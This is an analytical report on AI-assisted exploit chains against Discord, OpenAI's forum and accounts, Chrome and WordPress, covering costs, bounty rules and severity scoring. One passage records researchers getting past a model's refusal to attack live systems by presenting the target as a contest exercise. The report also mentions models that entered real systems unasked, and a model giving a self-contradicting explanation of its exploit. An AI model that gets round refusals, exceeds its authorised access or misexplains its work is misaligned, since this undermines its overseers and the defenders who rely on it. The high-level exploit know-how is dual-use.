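The post includes Claude's long technical description of the chain. One section explains a check that the exploit runs early on to see whether the V8 flaw is ready to use. It first describes an error during this check as a sign that the flaw is ready, then as a sign that it isn't. Claude then wrote a question about whether the check gives the same answer in both cases, followed by a reply that the logic is subtler and the behaviour is intentional. But by Claude's own explanation, the check can give the wrong answer both when the flaw is ready and when it isn't.

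The model then writes that, in practice, the flaw is reliably ready on the first attempt. This does not support the explanation, because a check that returns "yes" too early would also appear to succeed on the first attempt. The exploit could still run because its next stage actually tested the flaw by trying to read memory that should have been out of reach.

The calculator is good evidence that the chain worked on that computer, but it doesn't show that the model correctly explained why. A developer using the explanation to decide whether a fix is complete, or a defender using it to write a rule to detect attacks, would first need to test the relevant claims in a debugger. Pedhapati published the model's contradictory passage unchanged, so a person's name on a report does not guarantee that the person has corrected the model's explanations.

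### From the forum to OpenAI's code

By the summer, Pedhapati, Harsh Jaiswal and Rahul Maini were looking for flaws at the top AI companies, with Jaiswal leading the work. They described the OpenAI attack that September in *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026).

OpenAI's user forum runs on Discourse, a widely used forum program, and people can log in with their OpenAI accounts. The team suspected that an attacker who controlled the forum could use this login to reach other OpenAI services. They had studied Discourse before and knew it was a hard target, so they looked for a weakness in the software it depends on.

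On 23 July they found that Discourse's usual image checker could not read HEIF files, the format of many iPhone photos, so Discourse passed them to another program, which opened them with a library called libheif. Any forum user could therefore send a file straight to that library. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of Discourse's software and asked it to inspect the installed version of libheif. The model found that this version lacked some security fixes, including one for a flaw that could let a picture corrupt the program's memory.

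This was another patch gap. Cornelißen checked the public advisories for *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (2026) and found that the flaw, CVE-2026-32882, had been public since 19 May and was fixed in a newer version of libheif. Discourse built its software on Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that was still supplying older, vulnerable versions of the library. Debian usually stays on the same version of a library and copies only the security fixes into it. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, libheif's developers had changed the faulty code the year before but had not labelled the change as a security fix, which made it easy to miss.

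The attack went through these steps:

1. A picture sent to the forum exploited the flaw in libheif and let the researchers run their own code on the forum's server.
2. From the server, they gained an administrator's control of the forum.
3. A flaw in OpenAI's sign-on system let them turn forum logins into access to the same people's accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
4. Some of those people were OpenAI employees, and one employee's Codex account could reach OpenAI's internal code on GitHub.

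The sign-on flaw made the attack much more serious than a forum break-in. Trent (2026) points out in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* that the same method could have worked from any other service that used this login. Employees did not have to click on anything, because having logged in to the forum was enough.

### What the models contributed

Opus 4.8 wrote an exploit for libheif that worked with memory randomisation switched off, but over several sessions it failed to make the exploit reliable against Discourse's real settings. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and the team gave the same problem to a new session. According to Trent, Opus 5 had a working exploit in about three hours. The team then adapted it to Discourse's processor type and memory management and tested it on their own copy of Discourse. Between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 25 July, they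 gained control of OpenAI's forum.

The model refused to write exploits against live remote systems, so the researchers gave it a target that looked like an exercise from a hacking contest. The refusal did not prevent the attack, because an exploit developed on a private copy can also work on the live server.

Trent argues that headlines about Claude hacking OpenAI exaggerate the model's role. The researchers chose the company, traced the path of an uploaded picture, built the test environment and found the sign-on flaw. They also decided what to do with their access, whereas in other cases testers' models entered real systems unasked. But the chain could not start without the libheif exploit, and the team did not have a reliable one until Opus 5 wrote it. Experienced exploit developers could probably have written it themselves with more time, so the model's main contribution was speed. The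 team went from its first look at the picture uploads to OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours.

### Proving access without reading the code

The researchers wanted to prove that they could reach the internal code, but without learning anything confidential, so they used an employee's Codex account to open a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if somebody accepts it. It proposed a harmless change to a README, a text file that introduces a project. The pull request showed that an attacker could submit changes to OpenAI's main codebase, and the researchers could make it without opening the code. They stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC.

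Outsiders can check parts of this account. Discourse published an advisory about the image flaw, and OpenAI paid a bounty for the flaw on its side. The report omits the link to the pull request at OpenAI's request, so the public must rely on Hacktron's description of that step. In its comment in the report, OpenAI addresses the scope of the bounty and does not dispute that the researchers gained access.

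### Whether the researchers had permission

A bug bounty permits outsiders to test only what its rules cover. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report flaws, and refers them to its bounty programme for detailed rules. According to OpenAI's comment, those rules explicitly excluded the forum, so the bounty did not cover the break-in there. Discourse ran the server, so OpenAI probably could not have authorised an attack on it without Discourse's agreement. Jaiswal and colleagues do not mention getting advance permission from either company, or from the employees whose accounts they entered.

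OpenAI nevertheless accepted the report on the sign-on flaw and paid $6,500 for it on 1 September. It specified that the award was for the finding on OpenAI's side, not for the actions against Discourse.

The most debatable part is that the researchers entered employees' accounts when OpenAI already had their report. They submitted it between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC, after confirming that the problem affected other OpenAI products. Between 13:30 and 15:30, they entered the accounts and opened the pull request, and then they added this evidence to the report. It showed how much damage an attacker could do, which companies often want to know before they decide how urgent a flaw is. But the accounts could have led to employees' private conversations, emails and Slack messages. The researchers could probably have demonstrated the sign-on flaw with their own forum accounts, though that would not have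 shown whether an attacker could get from the forum to OpenAI's code.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first submission. Discourse answered the next day, a Sunday, and had a fix ready on Monday. It also put image processing in a sandbox so a future flaw in the library would give an attacker less access.

Trent considers $6,500 far too little for a finding that a criminal could have sold for much more. An earlier version of OpenAI's bounty policy set $6,500 as the highest ordinary payment per vulnerability and allowed up to $20,000 in exceptional cases. In November, the company raised its top reward to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

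The team then looked for the same kind of weakness elsewhere. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* lists successful attacks on Slack, Meta's main products and GitHub Enterprise, among others. Some attacks worked only after thousands of uploads. Testing like this can disrupt a service that other people are using, which is one reason to ask for permission first. Trent reports that the malformed pictures crashed image processors and that, by Hacktron's account, only Shopify noticed, although Heelan had warned that a single mistake on a live system can alert the defenders.

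### What changed in three months

| | Discord, April | OpenAI, July |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 |
| Flaws in the chain | Two in V8 | One in an image library, one in a sign-on system |
| Work by the models | Exploits for both flaws | Finding the missing fix and exploiting the library |
| Time | About a week | Less than 72 hours |
| People | One, for about 20 hours | Three, hours not published |
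| Cost of model use | $2,283 | Part of a campaign that cost less than $3,000 |
| Target | A test copy | Live systems |

The July project provides the clearest evidence that the models had improved, because Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 worked on the same flaw. Opus 5 had advantages, though, since by the time Anthropic released it, the team had already located the flaw and knew where Opus 4.8 had got stuck. The comparison with April is weaker, because an image library is a different kind of target from V8 and the attack on it did not have to get through a sandbox built to contain this kind of damage. We therefore can't infer from the three hours for libheif how long Opus 5 would have needed for the Discord chain.

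The researchers' work changed too. In April, Pedhapati spent much of the time keeping the model on course. In July, the team had similar trouble with Opus 4.8, but after they gave the problem to Opus 5, their remaining work was mostly adapting the exploit, getting through the sign-on system and reporting the flaws. *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw* (Johnson, 2026) notes that Hacktron describes its researchers as leading the wider campaign, with the models assisting. The total hours worked may not have fallen, since three people took part.

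The cost per target probably fell. Hacktron spent $2,283 on one chain in April, but less than $3,000 on the whole image-library campaign. Divided among just the five best-known targets (OpenAI's forum, Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and the web framework Next.js), that is less than $600 each. Much of the saving came from attacking the same library repeatedly. Each new target still took Hacktron about one to three days with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers had to work out which version of the library the target used and tailor the pictures to that version.

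## XBOW: a full Chrome chain in six days

Between 2 and 7 August 2026, the security company XBOW built a full exploit chain against Google Chrome on Windows. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker's program to start outside every sandbox. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, did much of the work. Google reproduced the attack, fixed the three flaws behind it and paid XBOW $250,000. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) gives the company's technical account.

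XBOW's chain was harder to build than Hacktron's Discord chain because XBOW attacked a current version of Chrome with both sandboxes on. All three flaws were zero-days, so XBOW had to find them itself instead of working from published fixes.

### Five campaigns at once

XBOW did not ask one agent to produce the whole exploit. It ran five campaigns in parallel, each with a narrow goal:

- searching broadly for vulnerabilities
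- corrupting memory inside the V8 script engine
- escaping V8's sandbox
- escaping the process sandbox around the renderer
- joining the parts into one attack

XBOW gave each stage of the chain what Dolan-Gavitt calls a clean interface, an agreement about what that stage supplies to the next. If the engine stage must supply the ability to read and write memory inside V8's sandbox, any flaw that gives this ability will do. The agents working on the next stage don't need to know which flaw it is, and they can start before anyone has found one.

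Running the searches in parallel saves time but costs more money, because it uses tokens on every stage from the first day, including stages that may turn out to be useless if another one fails. With a deadline of a few days, XBOW could hardly have run three searches one after another.

XBOW also prepared backup routes and ended up needing one. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that a version of the chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws in it. XBOW replaced that part and kept the rest. A Russian news report, Antipov's *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows* (2026), goes further, saying that the first version did not qualify for the reward.

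Google pays only for the first usable report of a flaw it didn't already know about. According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, a flaw also counts as known if Google's automated tests find it within 48 hours of the report.

An invented example shows how much a backup helps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Google already knows about any given flaw, independent of the others. A chain of three flaws then has a 27% chance of containing at least one that Google knows. If the team has a backup flaw for every stage, it can assemble a chain of three unknown flaws 97% of the time. The real risks are probably not independent, because other people are searching the same code with the same models and may find both the original and the backup.

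The same design would be useful to criminals. Normally, fixing any one flaw breaks the whole chain. An attacker with interchangeable parts could switch to another flaw for the same stage, so defenders would have to fix every flaw that works for that stage to break the chain.

### What the agents and the people did

According to Dolan-Gavitt, the agents searched Chrome's source code, tested hypotheses, built proofs of concept and developed stages of the exploit. The Hacker News says the agents wrote the first drafts of the exploit, which suggests that somebody revised them. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join.

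The researchers made most of the decisions that could have wasted the week. An agent can test whether its exploit works, but someone has to decide that a search has gone on too long, or that a flaw with a working exploit still doesn't fit the rest of the chain. Challenging results also guards against fake successes like those in the controlled tests. Google's engineers reproduced the chain themselves, so the final check did not depend on XBOW.

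The sources differ on how many people took part. XBOW's press release, which Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社) published in Chinese as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), describes one researcher working with the agents. The Hacker News names Dolan-Gavitt as that researcher, but Dolan-Gavitt's own account uses "we" throughout and refers to XBOW's researchers in the plural. One person may have directed the agents while colleagues helped with particular problems.

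XBOW's account also doesn't say how many hours people spent supervising the agents, whereas Hacktron reported 20. Dolan-Gavitt left the chronology and the management of the agents for a talk at the Unprompted conference at the end of October. The written account therefore doesn't show how independent the agents were. Its description would fit a researcher who redirected the search once a day or one who did so every ten minutes.

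Some coverage claimed more than the evidence supports. Antipov's headline says XBOW's AI built the chain on its own, while the article's last sentence says the project does not prove this. XBOW's press release calls the award the first of its kind for an autonomous platform, but also quotes the company's chief executive, Oege de Moor, crediting the combination of human expertise and the model.

Unlike Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol was open to anyone who paid for it. But OpenAI's ordinary safety filters had stopped the earlier GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym, so anyone other than an approved security company may be refused when they ask for a Chrome exploit.

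### Three flaws and the boundaries they crossed

The chain follows the usual order of an attack on Chrome, but its last two parts are in the code that displays animated pictures and the program that records crashes, neither of which a user would be likely to associate with security.

| Stage | Location of the flaw | Boundary crossed | Capability gained | Google's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maglev, one of V8's compilers | The limits on what a page's script can do | Reading and writing memory throughout V8's sandbox | 3 September |
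| 2 | The decoder for animated WebP pictures | V8's sandbox | One write to a chosen place outside it | During the Chrome 152 releases |
| 3 | Crashpad, Chrome's crash handler | The renderer's process sandbox | Running code outside every sandbox | 25 August |

V8's compiler makes scripts run faster by relying on assumptions about their data. The flaw was that it treated a number that could still change as a constant. An attacker could exploit this error in steps to give a script control of the memory inside V8's sandbox.

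The attack escaped V8's sandbox through a mistake in Blink, the part of Chrome that turns a page's contents into what the user sees, rather than a flaw in the sandbox itself. V8 deliberately leaves one property of its data unprotected, and Blink wrongly relied on that property when it decoded animated images. A person or an agent who reviews either component alone could easily miss the mistake, because it depends on how the two interact. The mistake gave the attacker a single write outside the sandbox, a modest gain compared with the free access to the whole process's memory that many browser attacks aim for at this point.

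An attacker who controlled the renderer could escape Chrome's sandbox through Crashpad, which examines a failed process when part of Chrome crashes and records what happened. Crashpad runs outside the sandbox, but it has to read data from processes inside, which an attacker may already control. Crashpad's code relied on a wrong assumption about the renderer it was examining, which let the attacker corrupt Crashpad's own memory and run code there without the renderer's restrictions. In XBOW's demonstration, that code opened the calculator.

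No single flaw would have been enough. An attacker who exploits only the compiler flaw is still confined by two sandboxes, and the Crashpad flaw is useful only to someone who can already tamper with the renderer.

Outsiders can check much of this account because Google's release notes credit Dolan-Gavitt with two of the flaws and XBOW has published the cause of all three. As The Hacker News points out, Google and XBOW's technical account both assign the catalogue number CVE-2026-85045 to the V8 flaw. XBOW's press release assigns it to the picture decoder instead, and Antipov repeats this. CVE-2026-78952 is the Crashpad flaw, and the decoder flaw has no confirmed public number.

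XBOW said the flaws affected about a billion people, which is its estimate of how many people use Chrome on Windows. But the demonstration video shows the chain running in Chrome Beta, which Google gives to volunteers before general release. According to Chromium's FAQ, Google issues a CVE number for a flaw that affects Stable, the version most people use, or an older version. The V8 and Crashpad flaws have numbers, so they apparently affected one of those versions. The decoder flaw has no number, so it is harder to tell whether the complete chain ever worked on Stable, though the number could be missing for another reason, such as delay. Nobody has reported an attack that used these flaws against users.

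### What the chain cost

XBOW puts the model charges for the six days at roughly $40,000, or about $6,700 a day. Dolan-Gavitt reconstructed the figure from stored Codex logs. The reward was a little over six times as large, so counting only model charges, a team could fail at five such projects, succeed at the sixth and come out about $10,000 ahead.

Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a full Chrome chain took a team of four about six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. At an assumed cost to the employer of $20,000 a month per skilled researcher, that labour would cost between $480,000 and $720,000, so the team would lose money on a $250,000 reward.

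At the same rate, six days of one researcher's time costs about $5,700, which brings the total for the awarded chain to less than $46,000. The model bill is nearly nine tenths of that, whereas in Hacktron's Discord project the researcher's time was worth almost twice as much as the tokens. XBOW seems to have used a lot of computing to replace labour, although its labour cost is a guess because the hours are missing and the number of people is uncertain. Three researchers instead of one would raise the total to about $57,000, still far below the reward.

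The six days cover only the last part of XBOW's work on Chrome. According to The Hacker News, the company set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first full chain took two months. By 7 August, six to seven months had passed since the meeting, which is about the low end of XBOW's estimate for a team without language models.

There is still an improvement, since XBOW had two chains by then and its staff presumably had other work in those months. But the six days measure how quickly a team can build another chain once it has built one, has its tools ready and has learned which approaches fail. The $40,000 also leaves out salaries, the first chain, and any searches before August that led nowhere. Two months is a better guide for a company starting from nothing. In calendar time, that is three to four and a half times faster than the old estimate, compared with 30 to 45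 times faster for the six days.

The drop from two months to six days also has several possible causes. XBOW's team had gained experience, and their tools had probably improved. The model may have changed too. Dolan-Gavitt names only GPT-5.6 Sol, while Antipov says the agents also ran on earlier OpenAI models. Nobody has published a comparison that would separate these effects, such as a test of an older model with the same targets and researcher.

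The old estimate has no independent support either. It comes from XBOW, which sells automated security testing and benefits if the reduction in labour looks large. Dolan-Gavitt presents it as a professional judgement and lists no projects to support it. Some earlier chains surely took less time, and some took more. If the true figure were a quarter of the estimate, six to nine person-months, the awarded chain would still have needed only about a twentieth to a thirtieth of the labour, assuming one person did it. A sharp fall in labour is therefore a safer conclusion than any particular ratio.

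### Google's reward rules of April 2026

Google paid for the chain through its Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program, the browser's bug bounty. It had rewritten the program's rules in April, and this was the first full-chain award under the new ones. Google had paid that much before. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* describes a 2025 payment to a researcher known as Micky, whose exploit escaped the sandbox and opened the calculator in 70–80% of attempts.

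A full chain has to end with the attacker's code running outside the sandbox. Google (2023) offered up to $180,000 for the first full chain submitted during a limited period. Vumetric's *Google triples rewards for Chrome sandbox escape chain exploits* (2023) quotes the conditions. The attacker had to be able to carry out the whole attack remotely. The exploit also had to work on a Stable, Extended Stable or Beta version current at the time of the report, so a crash or a convincing description of how the flaws might fit together was not enough.

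According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, the 2026 offer is for full chains that reach the browser process on the latest operating systems and hardware. The browser process is the privileged part of Chrome that manages the others. XBOW's chain ended in the crash handler, and Google still paid the full amount. Google evidently cares more about whether the attacker escapes the sandbox than about which process the chain ends in.

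The April rules did not change the top reward but cut most of the rewards below it. The amounts in this table are maximums unless described as a base.

| Rules | Full compromise | Partial results | Base for a memory flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $250,000 | $90,000 for a controlled write outside the sandbox; $55,000 for running code inside it | $7,000 to $25,000 |
| April 2026 | $250,000 | Base multiplied according to how easily an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw | $500 |
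| October 2026 | $250,000 | $20,000 for a controlled write in a privileged process; $8,000 for one in the renderer | $2,000 |

The figures for 2024 come from reports by SecurityWeek, SC Media and TechRadar's *Google increases Chrome bug bounty rewards up to $250,000*. The $250,000 was then for running code in a process without a sandbox. In April 2026 Google also dropped bonuses it had introduced in 2025 for exploits that could read and write any memory or run code. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that researchers quickly pointed out that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former value. Google kept a separate bonus of about $250,000 for defeating MiraclePtr, a defence that makes it harder to exploit a program's use of memory it has already released.

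Google's reason was that AI had made it much easier to explain the cause of a flaw, suggest a fix and find variants of known problems, according to the announcement quoted in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026). Google's own tools could now do much of this too, so a long analysis was less useful to the company than proof that the flaw existed.

The company therefore asked for short reports containing a reproducer (an input that triggers the flaw) and the few files needed to confirm it. It also planned special versions of Chrome in which researchers could show that a flaw lets them read or change memory. These changes make the person who reports a flaw responsible for proving it, much as the stricter checks did in the controlled tests.

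Google said the cuts were not meant to save money. It had paid a record $17.1 million in rewards in 2025 and expected the total for 2026 to be higher. If the total does rise while many individual rewards shrink, Google must be paying for many more reports, or for more of the expensive kind.

Google kept its reward for full chains because it considered them difficult, and said it had been changing the structure of its products to make them even harder to build. Four months later, XBOW's agents helped to build one, which weakens the idea that difficulty keeps AI out of this category. But it was the only full chain to earn an award in the first six months of the new rules. Some people who could build one may instead have entered it in a contest or sold it to brokers, who Google admits may pay more.

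On 13 October, the day XBOW published its account, Google announced that it was partly reversing its cuts to Chrome bug rewards (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). The timing may be a coincidence. The base reward for memory flaws rose to $2,000. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the new amounts also apply to reports submitted after 30 April that Google had not yet assessed.

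Even at the higher rates, a chain's flaws earn far less separately than the full chain does. If Google had paid for XBOW's three flaws separately in October, with a generous reward for each type ($8,000 for the compiler flaw, $8,000 for the decoder flaw and $20,000 for the Crashpad flaw), the total would have been $36,000, less than XBOW's model bill. Under the April rules, the three base rewards totaled $1,500 before multipliers.

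A gap that large gives researchers a reason to keep a flaw to themselves until they have the rest of the chain. Meanwhile, the flaw stays open and somebody else may report it first. According to Chromium's FAQ, written before the April changes, researchers can report a flaw immediately, send the working exploit later, normally within six weeks, and still be considered for the higher reward. XBOW's August chain took six days, well within that period, but its first chain took two months and would have needed an extension.

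## WordPress: from two flaws in the core to control of the server

In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to build an exploit chain against WordPress, the most widely used program for running websites. Searchlight named it wp2shell. XBOW's Chrome chain worked only if someone opened a hostile web page, but an attacker using wp2shell doesn't have to wait for a victim, because websites accept requests from strangers. In August the security firm Calif used Codex to extend the attack from the website to the whole machine.

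Most WordPress vulnerabilities are in plugins, add-ons that only some sites install. Both flaws in wp2shell were in WordPress Core, which every WordPress site runs, so an anonymous visitor could take over even a fresh installation. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls wp2shell the first critical flaw of this kind in the core in nearly a decade.

### Who found the flaws

CVE-2026-63030 was in a feature that lets a program send WordPress several requests at once. WordPress checks each request before running it, but this flaw could make it check a request against the rules for a different one and then run it. CVE-2026-60137 was an SQL injection flaw, which lets outside text become part of a command to the site's database.

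WordPress (2026) credits Kues with finding the first flaw and combining the two into an attack. It credits three other researchers, who use the names TF1T, dtro and haongo, with finding the injection. According to Kues's account in Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra also found the injection, so two groups apparently discovered it independently. The credits don't show whether the other three researchers used AI.

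Both flaws were zero-days, like those in XBOW's project, because no fix existed when Kues built the chain. The model worked on the latest stable release. Kues then reported the result to WordPress, which fixed both flaws in version 7.0.2 on 17 July.

### Ten hours and $25

Kues gave the model the WordPress source code without its change history, and a folder for the source code of any other software it studied. Its instructions were to find a way for an anonymous visitor to run code on the server, and to use up to four agents for at least six hours. They were adapted from instructions that OpenAI had published after its model solved a mathematics problem.

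Some of the restrictions came from Kues's experience with earlier models, which tended to search old changes and the internet for hints. Kues considers this a waste of tokens when the goal is a new flaw. The models also made the task easier by assuming settings that hardly any real site uses, so Kues required an attack on a typical installation.

When Kues returned, the model reported that it could read the site's database without logging in. Kues doubted this, set up a fresh WordPress site on another server and asked the model for the administrator's email address. The model produced it within minutes. Kues then asked whether the flaw could lead to full control of the server, and about four hours later the model had a complete exploit chain. Building the whole exploit took just over ten hours.

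The $25 figure is an eighth of a $200 monthly subscription, because the work used half of one week's allowance. Hacktron's $2,283 for the Discord chain was a bill for tokens, so the two amounts don't show how much cheaper this project was to run. The $25 also leaves out Kues's time, including a day spent working out what the model had done and writing the report. Kues describes only the run that succeeded, so any failed attempts on WordPress or other targets would add to the cost.

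Kues is completely confident that no researcher could have found and finished the chain in ten hours without AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* says a person would have needed weeks or months. Nobody has tested either claim. Calif and Hacktron each rebuilt the full chain over the weekend after the fix, but they could study the fix, and Searchlight doesn't say what tools the two teams used. Their rebuilds confirm that the chain worked, but Kues is the only source for the ten hours and the $25.

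### From reading the database to running code

Together, the two flaws let an anonymous visitor read the database, but that wasn't enough to take over the site, because WordPress stores passwords and password-reset codes in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. Kues had first thought of stealing them, which would have worked only against a weak password.

The model instead used the injection to feed WordPress false records, which WordPress handled as its own. It combined several ordinary WordPress functions to make the program act briefly with an administrator's rights and create an administrator account for the attacker. Administrators can upload plugins, which are code that the server runs, so the attacker could then run code on the server without exploiting another flaw.

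This part surprised Kues most, and understanding it took much longer than the four hours the model needed to write it. It required detailed knowledge of functions in distant parts of the program, each of which worked roughly as its developers intended. A search that only lists faulty lines of code would have stopped at the injection.

### Severity scores and chains

Security teams usually decide what to fix first with the help of CVSS, a scoring system that runs from 0 to 10. WPScan, the organisation that issued the catalogue entries, gave the injection 5.9 and the route confusion, as it called the other flaw, 9.8. Others scored them differently:

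| Scorer | Injection | Route confusion |
|---|---|---|
| WPScan | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Wordfence | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| WordPress's advisories | Moderate | Critical |

Most of the disagreement comes from how the scores are calculated. For flaws like these, CVSS 3.1 adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for the harm it does, then rounds up. If an anonymous attacker can attack over the internet without anyone's help, the first number is 3.89 for a simple attack and 2.22 for one that depends on special conditions. The second number is 3.60 if the attacker can read all the data, 5.18 if they can also change it, and 5.87 if they can also take the system down.

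WPScan's *CVE-2026-60137* (2026) rates the injection as a difficult attack that only exposes data, which gives a score of 2.22 + 3.60 = 5.82, rounded up to 5.9. The attack was difficult because it needed a plugin or theme that passed a visitor's text to the faulty code. Censys, a company that scans the internet, explains that a default site cleaned the text before it reached that code.

The route confusion let an attacker skip that cleaning, which made the injection simple to carry out. That change alone raises the injection's score to 7.5, the figure in Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026). The score rises to 9.8 if it also counts the control an attacker gains at the end of the chain, although all three scores are for the same faulty line of code.

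The 9.8 that WPScan gave the route confusion is also, in effect, a score for the whole chain. WPScan's *CVE-2026-63030* (2026) describes the harm as the result of combining the route confusion with the injection. According to Symbiotic Security, the route confusion by itself only runs a request under rules that WordPress never checked it against. CISA's scores rank the two flaws in the opposite order, and UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) calls the severity "contested".

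The low score did little harm here, because one update fixed both flaws and WordPress forced it onto affected sites where it could. But if WordPress had received only the report from TF1T, dtro and haongo, it might reasonably have treated the injection as a moderate problem, as its own advisory still does (reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN766*, 2026). An attacker who already knew about the route confusion would then have had a critical exploit chain, while site owners saw a severity score of 5.9.

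Even after the chain was public, CISA set a different deadline for each flaw. It added both to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 21 July and gave federal agencies three days to deal with the route confusion. NVD's *CVE-2026-60137 Detail* shows a deadline of 4 August for the injection, which CISA had scored higher. CISA had judged that attackers could automate attacks on the route confusion but not on the injection, which may explain the difference.

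Language models make this weakness of single scores more serious. A product with 100 unfixed moderate flaws has 4,950 possible pairs, far more than most teams would examine by hand. Most pairs can't be combined into an attack, but an agent can try many of them at little expense. A security team would learn more from a note of what each flaw requires and what it lets an attacker do than from its score, since these determine whether the flaw can be chained with another.

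### Calif: from PHP to root

Most of WordPress is written in the programming language PHP. An attacker who has used wp2shell can run PHP on the server, but a careful administrator may have switched off the functions that start other programs and made the disk read-only. *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 2026) describes how Calif got past these limits and became root, the Linux user with control of the whole machine.

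Calif's chain, wp2root, starts with the same two WordPress flaws and then uses two others. One is an old memory flaw in PHP that was still unfixed when Calif published. The other is Copy Fail, which affects nearly every version of the Linux kernel from the previous nine years.

| Step | Access before | Access after |
|---|---|---|
| Two WordPress flaws | Anonymous visitor | Reading the database |
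| False records and ordinary WordPress functions | Reading the database | Administrator of the site |
| Uploading a plugin | Administrator of the site | Running PHP |
| PHP memory flaw | Running PHP within limits | Running machine code as the web server |
| Copy Fail | Running machine code as the web server | Root |

The last two steps don't depend on WordPress. Updating WordPress removes the flaws that start the chain, but an attacker who finds another way to run PHP can still use Calif's PHP exploit and then Copy Fail. Another flaw that raises a user's rights could also replace Copy Fail. Scoring each flaw separately understates the danger of this part too. CVSS gives Copy Fail a lower score because the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, but the earlier steps in the chain provide that ability.

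According to Ryan A., a skilled attacker would usually need a few weeks to build such a chain, and Calif did it with Codex in under an hour. Ryan A. doesn't say how long each step took, so it isn't clear which one Codex sped up most. Calif had already published an account of the PHP flaw, Copy Fail was public, and the team had built a similar WordPress chain in 2009. Much of the hour probably went into adapting and joining parts that Calif understood well. A team that had to find the PHP flaw first would have taken longer.

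The people at Calif knew that a memory flaw could take an attacker from PHP to machine code, which kinds of flaw would work, and what had to come next. Ryan A. calls this knowledge the key skill and says the model can do the rest once someone has it. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) interprets the project the same way. It also reports that researchers at the security firm elttam found models much more useful after a person had identified a promising direction.

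Kues's project is evidence against making this a general rule. Calif's example shows how quickly experts can carry out a plan they already have, but a model can sometimes supply the plan, as it did for Kues. Kues chose the target, set the conditions and asked for the next stage, but didn't know that reading the WordPress database could lead to an administrator's account until the model worked it out. Expertise still mattered for judging whether the result was real and explaining it to WordPress.

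Calif's researchers gained the necessary understanding by doing the slow work themselves. Ryan A. worries about how newcomers will gain it once a model can do that work for them.

Ryan A. presents the chain as ordinary work that attackers would do anyway, and doesn't claim that it wasn't worth doing before. But if the time needed fell from weeks to an hour, more servers would be worth attacking. A criminal might well spend an hour, but not weeks, getting from a small company's website to the server it runs on.

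### Publication, attacks and unpatched sites

Before releasing the fix, WordPress worked with hosting companies and content networks to block the attack on its way to websites. WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg says in ma.tt's *Important Security Update* (2026) that this protected the vast majority of sites before they updated. The protection may have been less complete. UT Austin RSOC cites the security company Patchstack as saying that attackers could evade nearly all the firewall rules published in the first hours.

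Searchlight announced the chain on 17 July but, as Tenable notes, withheld the technical details. It published them on 20 July, after giving site owners the weekend to update. Calif published wp2root, with working code, on 5 August.

The delay gave site owners little time, because attackers could use the fix to locate the flaws. Patchstack saw the first attacks about 90 minutes after the release. Wordfence, which was monitoring different sites, recorded the first probe it saw at 23:29 UTC, a little over four hours after the catalogue entries appeared, and the first attempt at the injection 13 minutes later. According to Censys, VulnCheck had listed more than two dozen public exploits by 19 July. Most of the early exploits only reached the database on a default site, but later ones gave attackers full control.

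Constantin (2026), in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*, says AI was helping attackers turn the flaws into working exploits within hours. Securonix says people made the public exploits by using AI to compare the old and new code. That would fit how Hacktron worked on Discord, but published exploits are weak evidence of who attacked real sites or what tools they used.

On 20 July Censys could see about 62.8 million WordPress sites, of which 15.9 million revealed their version. About 7.74 million of these, or 49%, ran a version vulnerable to the full chain. If the same share of the other sites were vulnerable, the total would be about 31 million, but sites that hide their version may be better maintained, and some vulnerable sites were behind a firewall.

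Organisations protected their most exposed servers first. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* reports that when the flaws became public, 60% of organisations that use WordPress had at least one vulnerable copy and 25% had one that was reachable from the internet. A day later, the shares were 50% and 10%. The only later figure comes from the hosting firm Falcon Internet, whose *wp2shell* (2026) reports that about 18% of the affected sites tracked by the security company Defiant were still unpatched in mid-August. This evidence is weaker, as the firm gets the date of the fix wrong.

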